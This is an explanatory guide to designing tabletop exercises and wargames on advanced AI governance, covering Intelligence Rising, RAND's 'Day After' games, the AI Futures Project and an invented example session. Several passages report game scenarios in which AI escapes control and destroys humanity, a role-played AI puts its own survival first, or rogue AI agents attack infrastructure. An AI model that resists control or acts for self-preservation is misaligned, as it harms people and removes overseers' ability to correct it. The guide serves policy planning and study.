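# How to design a tabletop exercise on advanced AI governance with human and AI players

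## What these exercises are and where they came from

In a tabletop exercise on advanced AI, people play governments, AI companies and other groups, and make decisions as an imagined crisis or race over the technology unfolds. A facilitator runs the session, which usually lasts a few hours, and tells the players the results of their choices. A few researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began playing these games in 2017, and government officials in at least five countries have since taken part.

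TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with twelve players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The game was set in 2026 when the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China to hold back Chinese AI. The moderator told the team that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. Research breakthroughs then put human-level AI within reach by 2027, but no team put any resources into safety that turn. The moderator warned that a catastrophe was only a matter of time unless the teams found a way to cooperate, and they kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

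That ending comes partly from the rules. The nonprofit behind the game Intelligence Rising employs researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years and think it likely to be dangerous. TIME points out that they built that view into the game. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, told the magazine he wanted players to leave with a gut sense of how fast things can go wrong, but he wasn't offering a forecast.

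The prize in the Paris game was *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which TIME defines as an AI system that can do almost any task better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Many writers set the bar lower, at doing most intellectual work about as well as a person can. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society deeply and more or less permanently. The game Intelligence Rising uses a stronger version, "radically transformative AI", which CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defines as AI that causes practically irreversible change, broad enough to reach most important parts of life and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world rather than by what a system can do, a designer can write a scenario about it without including AGI, for instance one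 in which a narrow system for designing viruses upends public health.

### The vocabulary of wargaming

The term *tabletop exercise* is common in emergency planning. EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* defines it as an informal meeting in which members of an emergency team talk through their roles and responses, usually with a facilitator's help. Exercises on AI are also discussions, but they usually give participants roles other than their own, so an academic might play a president.

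A *wargame* need not involve war. *Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, defines a wargame as any many-sided depiction of conflict in which the participants' decisions influence what happens next, which covers both chess and Dungeons & Dragons. In chess, the rules determine the result of a move, but in an open-ended game a player may announce anything that a real person in that position could do, and somebody then has to decide whether it works. Wargamers call that decision *adjudication*.

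Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, trace this split to the RAND Corporation, the American research organisation, where mathematicians and social scientists each built their own version of a "Cold War Game" in the 1950s. The mathematicians' version was quantitative, while in the social scientists' qualitative version, players said what they would do and a moderator ruled on the outcome where the game depended on it. Most tabletop exercises descend from the qualitative version, though several on AI have since borrowed dice and numbers from the quantitative one.

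A *seat* is one actor in the exercise, such as a government or a *lab* (a company that develops the most capable AI models), and may hold several people. A *move* is an action that a seat submits. Play proceeds in *turns*, each representing a fixed period in the scenario. A *run* is one complete playthrough with one group. The *facilitator* chairs the session, plays any parts of the world that have no seat, and in most designs also adjudicates. In larger games, this work goes to a team, which military gamers call the white cell. In the *debrief*, held after the last turn, everyone drops their role and the group works out what happened and why.

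An *inject* is new information or an event that the organisers introduce during play. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers whose government had backed a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, which criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the ministers had some leverage over the developer. In the second, the organisers removed that leverage by introducing an equally capable rival model with few safeguards and open weights, meaning anyone could download and run it. An inject like this raises the tension and also takes away the solution the players have just settled on, so they have to look for one that doesn't depend on a company's cooperation.

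In a *matrix game*, players argue for the effect of their moves. For example, the player representing the Chinese government might try to get around an export ban by buying chips through companies in third countries, arguing that the trade routes exist, customs checks are weak and the sellers want the money. Another player may answer that American intelligence is watching those companies. The facilitator weighs the arguments and decides what happens, perhaps with a die roll in which a stronger argument improves the odds of success. The format suits subjects that lack reliable numbers, but it rewards players for arguing well, whether or not they are right.

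A *megagame* puts dozens of players into teams in one room. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's post from 2026, describes a Berkeley playtest of D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame*. About 40 people played three rounds in teams that included OpenAI, the Chinese government, "Capital" and "The Public". With that many players, teams can strike deals that no facilitator planned, and the facilitator has far more moves to rule on.

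### Two meanings of an "AI-controlled role"

A client who asks for an "AI-controlled role" could mean either of two things, and the designer has to know which. An *AI-run seat* is one where a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) makes the decisions, whatever actor the seat represents. The *AI character* is the seat that represents the advanced AI systems in the story, whether a person or a model plays it.

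An AI can play a seat in an exercise that has no AI characters. In November 2025, the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University ran a wargame about a conflict in the Arctic, in which NATO defence attachés played the allies and an AI played Russia. The organisers wanted to find out how well the AI would do as an opponent. According to NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the AI had to make one national decision each turn, which could combine several actions, within limits meant to reflect Russia's real ones.

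In the reverse case, a human plays an AI character. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler recalls playing a rogue AI in a group of a dozen people, including people playing the US president and chief of staff. Dice determined his character's values, and he got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler immediately saw the weakness of having a human play this role, because the character was soon supposed to be far cleverer than any human.

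In many exercises, people make all the decisions and no one speaks for the AI. RAND's "Two Moonshots" scenario is one example. China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks Washington for support. Guided by a simulated national security advisor, the players diagnose what the news means for the United States and recommend a course to the president (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Even an exercise about rogue AI can do without an AI character. The *Infinite Potential* report on the "Robot Insurgency" scenario (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. No one played the agents, so they could not bargain with the humans or change plans when the humans did.

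An exercise can also have both an AI character and AI players. A person may play the AI character while language models play, say, a trade union and a chip company, or a language model may play the advanced AI itself. There seems to be no published account of an exercise in which a language model does that. The closest is the simulation in *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (Ghiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), in which Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, and Gemini and DeepSeek's model play their own makers. Claude's task there is to run a company that competes for computing power, money and influence, and no player decides what Anthropic's AI does.

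That simulation has no human players, and neither does the nuclear crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three language models played opposing leaders. Exercises that mix human and AI players are closer to what a designer of tabletop exercises needs. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel have had people play alongside and against simulated personas.

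### From a three-person role-play to government exercises

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, visited the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute in Oxford that has since closed, and took part in a role-play about the future of AI with Cotton-Barratt and Page. CSER says the role-play did not end well but doesn't explain how. Avin then surveyed the ways people try to explore AI's future and concluded that role-play was an important one. Avin (2024) writes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a later edition of that survey, that this conclusion led directly to Intelligence Rising.

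*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) explains the choice of role-play. It draws on the policy scholar Edward Parson, who held that role-play suits problems in which the outcome depends on several parties' interacting decisions, nobody has a clear list of the options, and large organisations may have to work together. It adds two conditions from the forecasting literature, that people expect large changes and that the decision makers are in conflict. Advanced AI meets all five well. Militaries recognised the value of role-play for their own problems much earlier, and Avin and colleagues date the first wargames to Prussia in the late eighteenth century.

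For two years the designers ran the game with almost no rules. In more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 people, players chose their own roles and did what they liked. This gave great variety, but it also made patterns across games hard to see, and the results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works. So the designers began to decide more in advance, and at a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019 they produced the first complete structured version, with set roles and a chart of which technologies unlock which. The structure made sessions more alike and, according to CSER, let less expert facilitators run them.

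Testing of an online version began in April 2020. In-person play resumed in 2022, when a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the game. Gruetzemacher prefers to play in person. He complained in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that online players tend to lose interest or do their email. By July 2024, facilitators had overseen 43 games in about four years. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on these games for a paper about the patterns they had seen, most prominently how destabilising a race between developers becomes.

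Governments were trying the method too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out American and Chinese choices against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

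The second well-known exercise comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass human beings. The exercise starts in April 2027 of that scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outdoes the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The scenario itself drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises with hundreds of people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. The project says on an undated page that it has run the exercise over 30 times, so the true figure may be well above that. Researchers from the leading labs, congressional staff and journalists have played. Most runs end with the creation of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and a few have escalated into a world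 war.

RAND's "Day After" games on AGI last about two hours each and put players in the position of a government that has just received alarming news. Around October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people a session. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of ten runs of a scenario about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, or about 12 a run. RAND's most recent total, in *"Day After" AGI Games*, is "hundreds" of simulations. It has no date or breakdown by scenario, so it is unclear whether RAND has run many more games since Girven's count or now counts other kinds of session as well.

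The three European exercises with FlowGPT used RAND's method and were part of a joint programme with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise that became the basis of CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

### An example exercise

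This report uses an invented design, the *example exercise*, to make the choices in such a session easier to follow. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are illustrative, but they are close to real practice. The AI Futures Project also plays for four hours, with 8 to 14 people, and Adler's rounds lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months each.

The example exercise takes four hours. It has five 30-minute turns, each representing three months, so the players cover fifteen simulated months in two and a half hours. The other hour and a half is for the briefing, breaks and debrief. Twelve people fill seven seats, and language models fill four more.

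| Seat | Who plays it |
|---|---|
| US government | 3 people |
| Chinese government | 2 people |
| Leading US lab | 2 people |
| Rival US lab | 2 people |
| Civil society coalition | 1 person |
| Press and public | 1 person |
| AI character | 1 person |
| European Commission | language model |
| Chinese AI company | language model |
| Trade union federation | language model |
| Chip manufacturer | language model |

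## Deciding the purpose, the players and the length

Whether the example exercise has the right seats and length depends on its purpose. An exercise that teaches newcomers how an AI race works can steer them towards the lesson. If the organisers want to find out what officials would do in a crisis, steering ruins the result, because the players' choices will reflect what the organisers expected. An exercise meant to produce new policy ideas needs players who disagree and rules loose enough to allow odd proposals. To test a finished plan, the players need to follow it until it fails.

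A design can't serve all of these equally well. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a designer's trilemma, in which usefulness for analysis, realism and player engagement are in tension. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether export controls make labs race harder. Adding a Taiwan crisis makes the game more realistic, but if the labs then race harder, the researcher can't tell whether the controls or the crisis caused it. Leaving the crisis out gives a cleaner comparison, but the players may no longer behave as they would in the real world.

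Phoenix kept the rules of The Endgame, the Berkeley megagame, light and quick to learn because he had little time and was about to present the game to AI executives. This left a good deal unclear. According to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, players had no explicit limit on what they could do in a turn, and some were unsure whether the AI team was a superintelligence or a group of criminals using powerful models. That may not bother a conference audience, but it would be a problem for a researcher comparing runs, since two groups could be playing different games without knowing it.

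Intelligence Rising has a less obvious conflict between its aims. CSER wants to use the game both to make radically transformative AI feel more plausible to policy teams and to study how those teams think about it. But a session that achieves the first aim changes the thinking it is supposed to study. The designers have, however, made five versions for different audiences, including a board game for education and a free-form role-play for senior decision makers.

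### Bartels's four types of policy game

In her 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, Elizabeth Bartels, who designs and studies wargames at RAND, sorted policy games by what the sponsor wants to learn. Her four types are system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. They cover games played for research, not for teaching.

A *system exploration* game draws out how the players think a problem works, including which actors matter, what depends on what, and where informed people disagree. RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, on the American and Chinese race to AGI, is a good example. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found over six runs that the players' advice depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. Those who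 thought it would wanted aggressive action, faster than normal government procedure allows. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The exercise showed where the players disagreed, but did not settle who was right.

An *alternative conditions* game changes one condition and compares the decisions players make. A good condition to vary is who carried out an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. Organisers could tell five groups that China was responsible and five similar groups that rogue AI was, and keep everything else the same. RAND's four runs can't provide this comparison because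 the team made small changes to the scenario between them to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible when exploring a problem. The European FlowGPT exercises can't provide it either. They added an open-weight rival in the second turn, but the same people met both conditions in the same order and had already spent a turn thinking when the rival appeared.

*Innovation* games are meant to find options that no one has listed yet. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND-designed tabletop exercises, interviews and published research to identify what businesses and civil society could do where governments are too slow. For example, insurers and large customers could write safety criteria into their contracts and checks. The paper's ideas can't be credited to the exercises alone, since they were one of three sources. Still, a game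 that seats only government departments is unlikely to produce an idea about insurance.

An *evaluation* game judges an existing plan. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis exercise on a possible loss of control at an AI lab. Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" (Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025)). A government without a plan should explore first and evaluate later. The FlowGPT exercises show how exploration can lead to evaluation. Shamir and colleagues found that officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and that they wanted agreed thresholds for declaring one. A government that wrote such thresholds could replay the scenario with new ministers and see whether they decided sooner.

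Sponsors often arrive with a question too broad for the result they want. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Bartels warned them that open questions tend to produce topics for further study, while focused ones tend to produce more specific hypotheses. A ministry that asks "How will AGI affect our security?" will probably get a list of worries. If it asks "Would our ministers shut down a data centre on the word of one company?", the designer can build a turn around that decision.

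### Advising one government or competing with others

Most exercises on advanced AI are either one-sided, with all players advising the same government, or contests, in which players in rival roles act against each other.

RAND's "Day After" games are the main example of the first. Ten to 16 people play on one team, usually as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. In the first turn, a subject expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The group then discusses what the government should aim for, which of its staff's options to recommend and what might follow. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or develops unexpectedly, and the group has to advise again. The facilitator ends by asking the players what they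 now think of their first response. The game takes two hours, and nobody has to prepare.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so what the players recommend in the first doesn't change the second. This makes the runs easy to compare and quick to repeat. The ten runs in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) took about 240 hours of players' time in total, which is enough for only five runs of the example exercise, in which twelve people play for four hours each.

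The drawback is that no other government responds to the players' plans. In the "Robot Insurgency" runs, players thought they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks against a rogue AI, but saw that they couldn't easily seek this while mobilising against China in the Taiwan Strait. No one played China, so they never found out whether Beijing would believe the American account, ask for something in return or exploit the confusion. A group can leave such a session satisfied with a plan that depends entirely on another government's goodwill.

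In a contest, someone plays that other government. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a local run of the AI Futures Project's game. The game includes roles for the US government, China, the leading company's management and safety team, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The facilitator rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. If the American player proposes a joint shutdown of data centres, the Chinese player can refuse, or agree and cheat. Players see their plans fail because of someone else's reasonable decision, which is hard to convey in a briefing.

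Contests need more time and preparation. They usually last three to six hours, and players do better with some background, so the Montréal organisers recommend reading *AI 2027* beforehand. Runs of the same contest also diverge, because each ruling changes what the next turn is about. A commenter on the megagame post who had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures exercise wished the results had faithfully reflected players' strategies, and felt that the game master's quick, improvised rulings had limited both games.

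The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise came somewhere between the two formats. Some participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played China. An organiser who has only two hours but can't leave out the other side could do the same by keeping most people in one advisory group and having two or three play the foreign government, which replies once per turn.

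Reported sizes and lengths vary widely, even for the same game. *AGI Animals wargame* describes how a group in the animal movement adapted the AI Futures exercise to fit four rounds into three hours, while the commenter on the megagame post remembered the exercise lasting more than six hours. Student games tend to be large. *Age of Intelligence*, from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, had thirty people in five teams, plus two wild-card roles.

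| Exercise | Format | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's "Day After" games | one-sided | 10–16 | 2 hours |
| Intelligence Rising | contest | 4–12 | about 4 hours |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | contest | 8–14 | about 4 hours |
| Age of Intelligence | contest | 30 | 3 hours |
| The Endgame | contest | about 40 | 90 minutes |

The one-sided games probably stay small because all the players share one conversation. In a two-hour game, 13 people get about nine minutes each, and less once the expert has given two briefings. In a contest, several conversations go on at once, so 40 people can all be busy. The main constraint is then the facilitator, who has to understand everything the players have agreed and decide what happens as a result.

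A longer exercise may not teach players more. The player who had tried both games thought they had "maybe" learned about as much from The Endgame's hour and a half as from the much longer AI Futures exercise. That is one person's impression, but it is a reason to question running a six-hour session purely for teaching. Length matters more when the subject unfolds slowly. Intelligence Rising covers ten to fourteen years in five to seven two-year turns, and a player who neglects safety early needs most of those turns to see the consequences.

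### Officials, former officials and business leaders

When the players are serving officials, the first constraint is their time. A two-hour session without homework fits into a working day, and the FlowGPT exercises drew 15 to 20 senior officials a session in that format. If the designer asks the same people for an afternoon, they may send their deputies, and the designer should then decide whether deputies suit the purpose. Deputies may be the better audience for teaching, since they will write the plans, but they are only stand-ins if the aim is to learn what a minister would decide.

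Serving officials also have to be able to say things their government hasn't said. The European Values Center for Security Policy, a Czech think tank, took the usual precautions when it ran a crisis simulation, not about AI, in Prague in November 2025. It used the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. It also kept out the media, banned recording, asked players and observers to put their devices away, and left the participants' names out of its report, *Dual-Escalation Crisis Simulation* (2026). Confidentiality is harder to protect when AI plays some of the seats, because the language model has to receive at least some of what the players decide. The organisers need to tell officials beforehand what information the model will receive and who will keep that information.

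Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones, even in public. They also know how a cabinet meeting goes and usually have more time. But their knowledge of current staff, powers and technology goes out of date, which matters more for AI than for most subjects. When the German newspaper *Die Welt* and a military university's wargaming centre simulated a Russian attack on Lithuania, they used former senior German and NATO officials, along with lawmakers and security experts (NDTV's *In wargame simulation Russia invades a European country then this happens*).

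RAND mixed the two. According to Smith and colleagues, the team first listed people whose current or most recent office dealt heavily with AI policy, then added agencies whose national security work AGI might affect. Invitees and RAND's own AI experts recommended others, and the team also approached policymakers who had shown an interest in AI even if their last job didn't involve it. It sent invitations to the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and to the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries, and most had at least five years in senior roles. The team set a minimum of ten players and chose only dates when it was confident of getting them.

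The resulting groups were very different. All eleven players in the fourth run were current or former officials, while the third run had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Over the four runs, 17 of the 50 players came from government. RAND wanted this breadth because nobody knows in advance whose experience will matter in an AGI crisis. That is a fair argument for using such groups to list issues and missing capabilities, but it is weaker support for any claim about what the US government would do. Smith and colleagues mostly attribute their findings to "participants" as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether deputy secretaries and junior analysts wanted the same things. The recruiting also favoured people already interested in AI, and a real cabinet may include several members who aren't.

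The designer also has to decide whether people play their own jobs. RAND asks for "light roleplay", in which players represent the interests and duties of a post but needn't imitate anyone who has held it. Two of the four groups included senior figures in roles they knew first-hand. Such players are valuable for testing a plan because they notice when an option is illegal or would take six months, though they may also defend their department out of habit. Swapping roles suits teaching better. An official who has to run a lab for an afternoon, with investors waiting and a rival two months behind, learns why companies resist a pause, but the official's decisions are poor evidence of what a real chief executive would do. The animal-movement group assigned roles by existing expertise, which is a reasonable middle course when the guests include people who know the labs or the media well.

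Business leaders are as short of time as ministers, and they can't discuss unreleased products in front of competitors. Both are reasons to invite one company's leadership at a time. Faculty's *AI Wargame Studio*, a commercial product from a British AI company, fits a contest between teams of executives into two hours. Choosing from a fixed list of permitted actions saves the teams time, as does having a language model decide the outcomes instead of a human. Another model-driven player acts as the competitive threat. Faculty's page is a sales description and includes no results.

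Many companies don't need a rival in their exercise. *Test your scenario* (2026), a guide from the Australian government's National AI Centre, describes an exercise limited to one organisation's own decisions. Three to five people, including the facilitator, spend an hour on a single problem, such as a customer chatbot that has begun to give misleading information. The hour includes ten minutes for the briefing, ten for a first discussion, thirty for injects that raise the pressure and ten for agreeing what to do. Participants receive the centre's basic guidance on using AI two weeks beforehand, but don't see the scenario until the day.

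The facilitator doesn't need seniority or technical knowledge, mainly a habit of asking for specifics. If someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where the organisation has recorded it. Groups tend to want to fix the chatbot or blame the supplier, and the facilitator brings them back to who was accountable. The session opens with a promise that nobody will be blamed, and should end with up to three priority problems and one to three actions that are realistic within a few months. This is close to an evaluation game, since it tests arrangements the organisation already has or thinks it has. It suits a board that wants to know whether anyone could switch off its chatbot on a Sunday, but it can't show how a regulator or a competitor would respond, because they appear only in the injects, if at all.

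### The timetable and staff of the example exercise

The example exercise is meant to teach its twelve players, a mix of officials and business leaders, how the choices of governments and labs limit each other. It therefore needs to be a contest in which at least some players take on jobs other than their own. Its results should not be used as evidence of what Washington or Beijing would do.

| Minutes from the start | Activity |
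|---|---|
| 0–20 | Briefing |
| 20–110 | Turns 1 to 3 |
| 110–125 | Break |
| 125–185 | Turns 4 and 5 |
| 185–230 | Debrief |
| 230–240 | Spare |

A student game derived from Intelligence Rising also has 150 minutes of play, split into five half-hour rounds with 20 minutes for making arrangements and 10 for presenting them (*AGI development role playing game*). The spare ten minutes protect the debrief, which still gets its full 45 minutes if the turns overrun by ten. If they overrun by more, the facilitator should drop the fifth turn, because without a debrief players may never learn which decision led to a catastrophe.

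Four people run the session. The lead facilitator chairs it and rules on outcomes. An assistant who knows AI policy collects the moves and checks whether they are feasible, an operator manages the four AI-run seats, and a fourth person only takes notes. This is more staff than the student game needs, which is one to three game makers for 8 to 20 players, because that game has no language models to manage.

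Some of the twelve players will cancel. In a contest, unlike in a one-sided exercise, this can leave an actor with no player, and three of the example's seats have only one person. If any of those seats become empty, the facilitator should fill them first, by moving someone from the three-person US government and then from one of the labs. Ten players are still enough to fill every seat. With fewer than seven, someone would have to hold two seats, and it is better to postpone.

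The organisers also need a rehearsal. The animal-movement group first ran the AI Futures exercise as written to learn how it worked, then ran it with its own scenario. It changed the design again before the session it cared about most.

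## Writing the scenario and its starting assumptions

Players can't look up most of what they need to know about advanced AI, because it hasn't happened yet. If the designer doesn't tell them how capable the AI is or who owns the best one, each player will make their own unstated assumptions, and two players can argue for half an hour before noticing that they are imagining different systems. In RAND's "Two Moonshots" runs, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what each player meant by AGI.

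The method behind *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a scenario set by the European think tank CFG, includes a useful checklist. CFG started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that were fairly independent of each other. Each has a threshold, so "Automated AI R&D", for instance, means that AI agents can make the entire research process at least three times faster. A designer should set thresholds like these even if the scenario needs a different list, because players will read "AI is speeding up research" in very different ways.

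Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 possible worlds. CFG discarded those that made no sense, such as worlds where an American lab is a year ahead of every competitor but less than a year ahead of China. It also dropped worlds with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It considered these plausible but less useful to policymakers. A designer can also leave out plausible worlds, but should tell the players, or they may leave thinking that powerful open-weight models always lead to large-scale misuse.

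### Seven assumptions and what they do to play

The *start date* determines how much of today's world the players can take for granted. RAND sets its "Day After" games 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players that politics, technology and security weaknesses are the same as today except where the scenario changes them. The AI Futures Project starts its exercise in April 2027 because that was the last point in its scenario where its predictions felt anywhere near robust. It also expected no major government intervention before then and extreme measures soon after. Players therefore start just as the big decisions begin, and the designer has to guess as little as possible about what happens before.

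*What AI can do at the start* determines which moves players can make. An AI that codes better than the best programmers lets a lab speed up its own research. One that can do most office jobs also threatens employment, which gives the players representing a trade union and a finance ministry something to do. It is best to describe the AI by the tasks it can finish rather than by labels such as AGI.

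*How fast AI improves* determines whether slow institutions matter. A Paris Peace Forum (2026) white paper puts the doubling time of one measure of AI capability at 4.7 months in early 2026, down from an estimate of eight months in late 2025. Over the example exercise's fifteen simulated months, that measure would grow a little under fourfold at the older rate and about ninefold at the newer one, so a parliament that needs a year to pass a law would face a very different technology in each case.

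The designer also has to decide what AI improvement depends on. If it depends mainly on computing power, a treaty on data centres can slow it down. If a researcher could find a method that works on modest hardware, the treaty may fail. Readers disagreed about this when the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A facilitator who hasn't settled the question beforehand will have to do so on the spot when somebody proposes a shutdown.

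*Who leads, and by how much*, determines how much a lab gives up by being cautious. In the example exercise, a lab with a three-month lead loses all of it by pausing for one turn, while a lab with a year's lead can pause for several turns and still be ahead. The number of leaders matters too. Two scenarios from the Canadian workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* assume that people can control superintelligence. CIGI associates extremely fast, AI-driven war with the scenario that has two or more such systems, and global tyranny with the scenario that has only one.

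*How well alignment works* determines what kind of danger the players face. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. If it works, the players' main problem is who controls the AI. If it fails, they first have to notice, so the designer should also decide how good the labs' tests are. An exercise can be difficult even without a rogue AI. RAND's *Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games, and in nearly all of them players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers far faster than retraining could help.

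*Which facts are public* determines who can react. If a lab keeps its best model secret, the press can't report on it and the government may not know it has a decision to make. For each important fact, the designer should note whether everyone knows it at the start, only certain players do, or no one does until an inject reveals it.

*Which leaders are in office* affects how cautious and how competent a government is. The start date can determine whether those leaders change during the exercise. If the example exercise began in January 2028, its fourth turn would include an American presidential election and its fifth an inauguration, so the US team might have to reverse its policy near the end. Starting in July 2027 avoids this because the last turn ends in September 2028, a few weeks before the vote.

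### Real or invented names

In June 2026, NATO held an exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, set in an invented country called Perantsa. According to natoaktual.cz, the scenario had Karti, an invented authoritarian neighbour, cut off Perantsa's electricity with a cyberattack. Ukrainian officials played the attackers and spread AI-generated messages that accused the government of incompetence and corruption while offering help to the victims. When the countries are invented, players don't have to defend their own government's record, and no foreign ministry complains that its country was cast as the attacker.

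Teams in Cyber Coalition, NATO's largest cyberdefence exercise, used to protect an imaginary ally, but in 2026 they defended digital versions of their own countries. Irish planners chose to test the energy sector because the national electricity company was sending 18 people, its largest group so far (The Irish Times' *'There is real pressure'* (2026)). This let the people who would have to restore power in a real attack practise doing it. NATO still did not identify any country as the adversary (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre hybride* (2026)).

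Exercises on AI usually combine real countries with invented AI models. A Munich run of the AI Futures exercise went further and offered roles such as Sam Altman, Xi Jinping and *The New York Times*. Famous names need little explanation, but they tempt players to do impressions, and they go out of date as soon as someone changes jobs. Using real companies is also awkward when their employees or competitors are in the room.

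The example exercise uses real governments, invented companies and no named politicians. Players will still guess which real company the "leading US lab" represents. The designer can make guessing harder by giving the lab features of several companies.

### A fixed crisis or an open future

In a fixed crisis, the designer writes the events of every turn in advance, while in an open future the designer writes only the starting point and the players' decisions determine what happens next. The early, free-form version of Intelligence Rising was almost entirely open and, according to CSER, usually ran until radically transformative AI appeared. RAND's "Day After" games are fixed crises, but RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a different kind of game, about how national leaders develop and use AGI and how this changes relations between states.

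Errors in the starting assumptions do more damage in a game with an open future than in one about a fixed crisis. If the designer misjudges the speed of AI progress, the second turn of a fixed crisis may look slightly odd. In an open game, the error grows every turn, and by the fifth the players may have an AI far stronger or weaker than the designer intended.

Most contests start open and keep up the pressure with injects, which can be very simple. In a one-day exercise in Brussels, about thirty people without computers tried to understand an attack on large hospitals in three European countries (We Demain's *Le jour où l'Europe a simulé une cyberattaque*). About every two hours, they received short, contradictory bulletins from the press, social media and official bodies. They first suspected terrorists, then a country close to Russia, then industrial rivals. One participant said even the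 first target surprised the group, which had expected an attack on energy.

Contradictory bulletins only work if the facilitator knows what really happened, since players will investigate and need consistent answers. A four-hour exercise has less room for contradictory bulletins than a full-day one. One inject per turn is enough, and the designer should cut any inject that wouldn't change anybody's decision.

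### Robot Insurgency

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario depends on the government not knowing who is responsible for a cyberattack. The players, as members of the Principals Committee, learn that the attack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and an intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The government is considering shutting down digital systems and taking military action against suspected states.

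In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months from spring 2025, with 14, 13, 12 and 11 players. All four groups spent part of the first turn debating who was behind the attack, because the right response depended on the answer:

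| If the culprit was | Players wanted |
|---|---|
| China | to treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks |

Players also looked for steps that made sense no matter who was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Fear of further attacks made players more willing to accept aggressive or disruptive measures.

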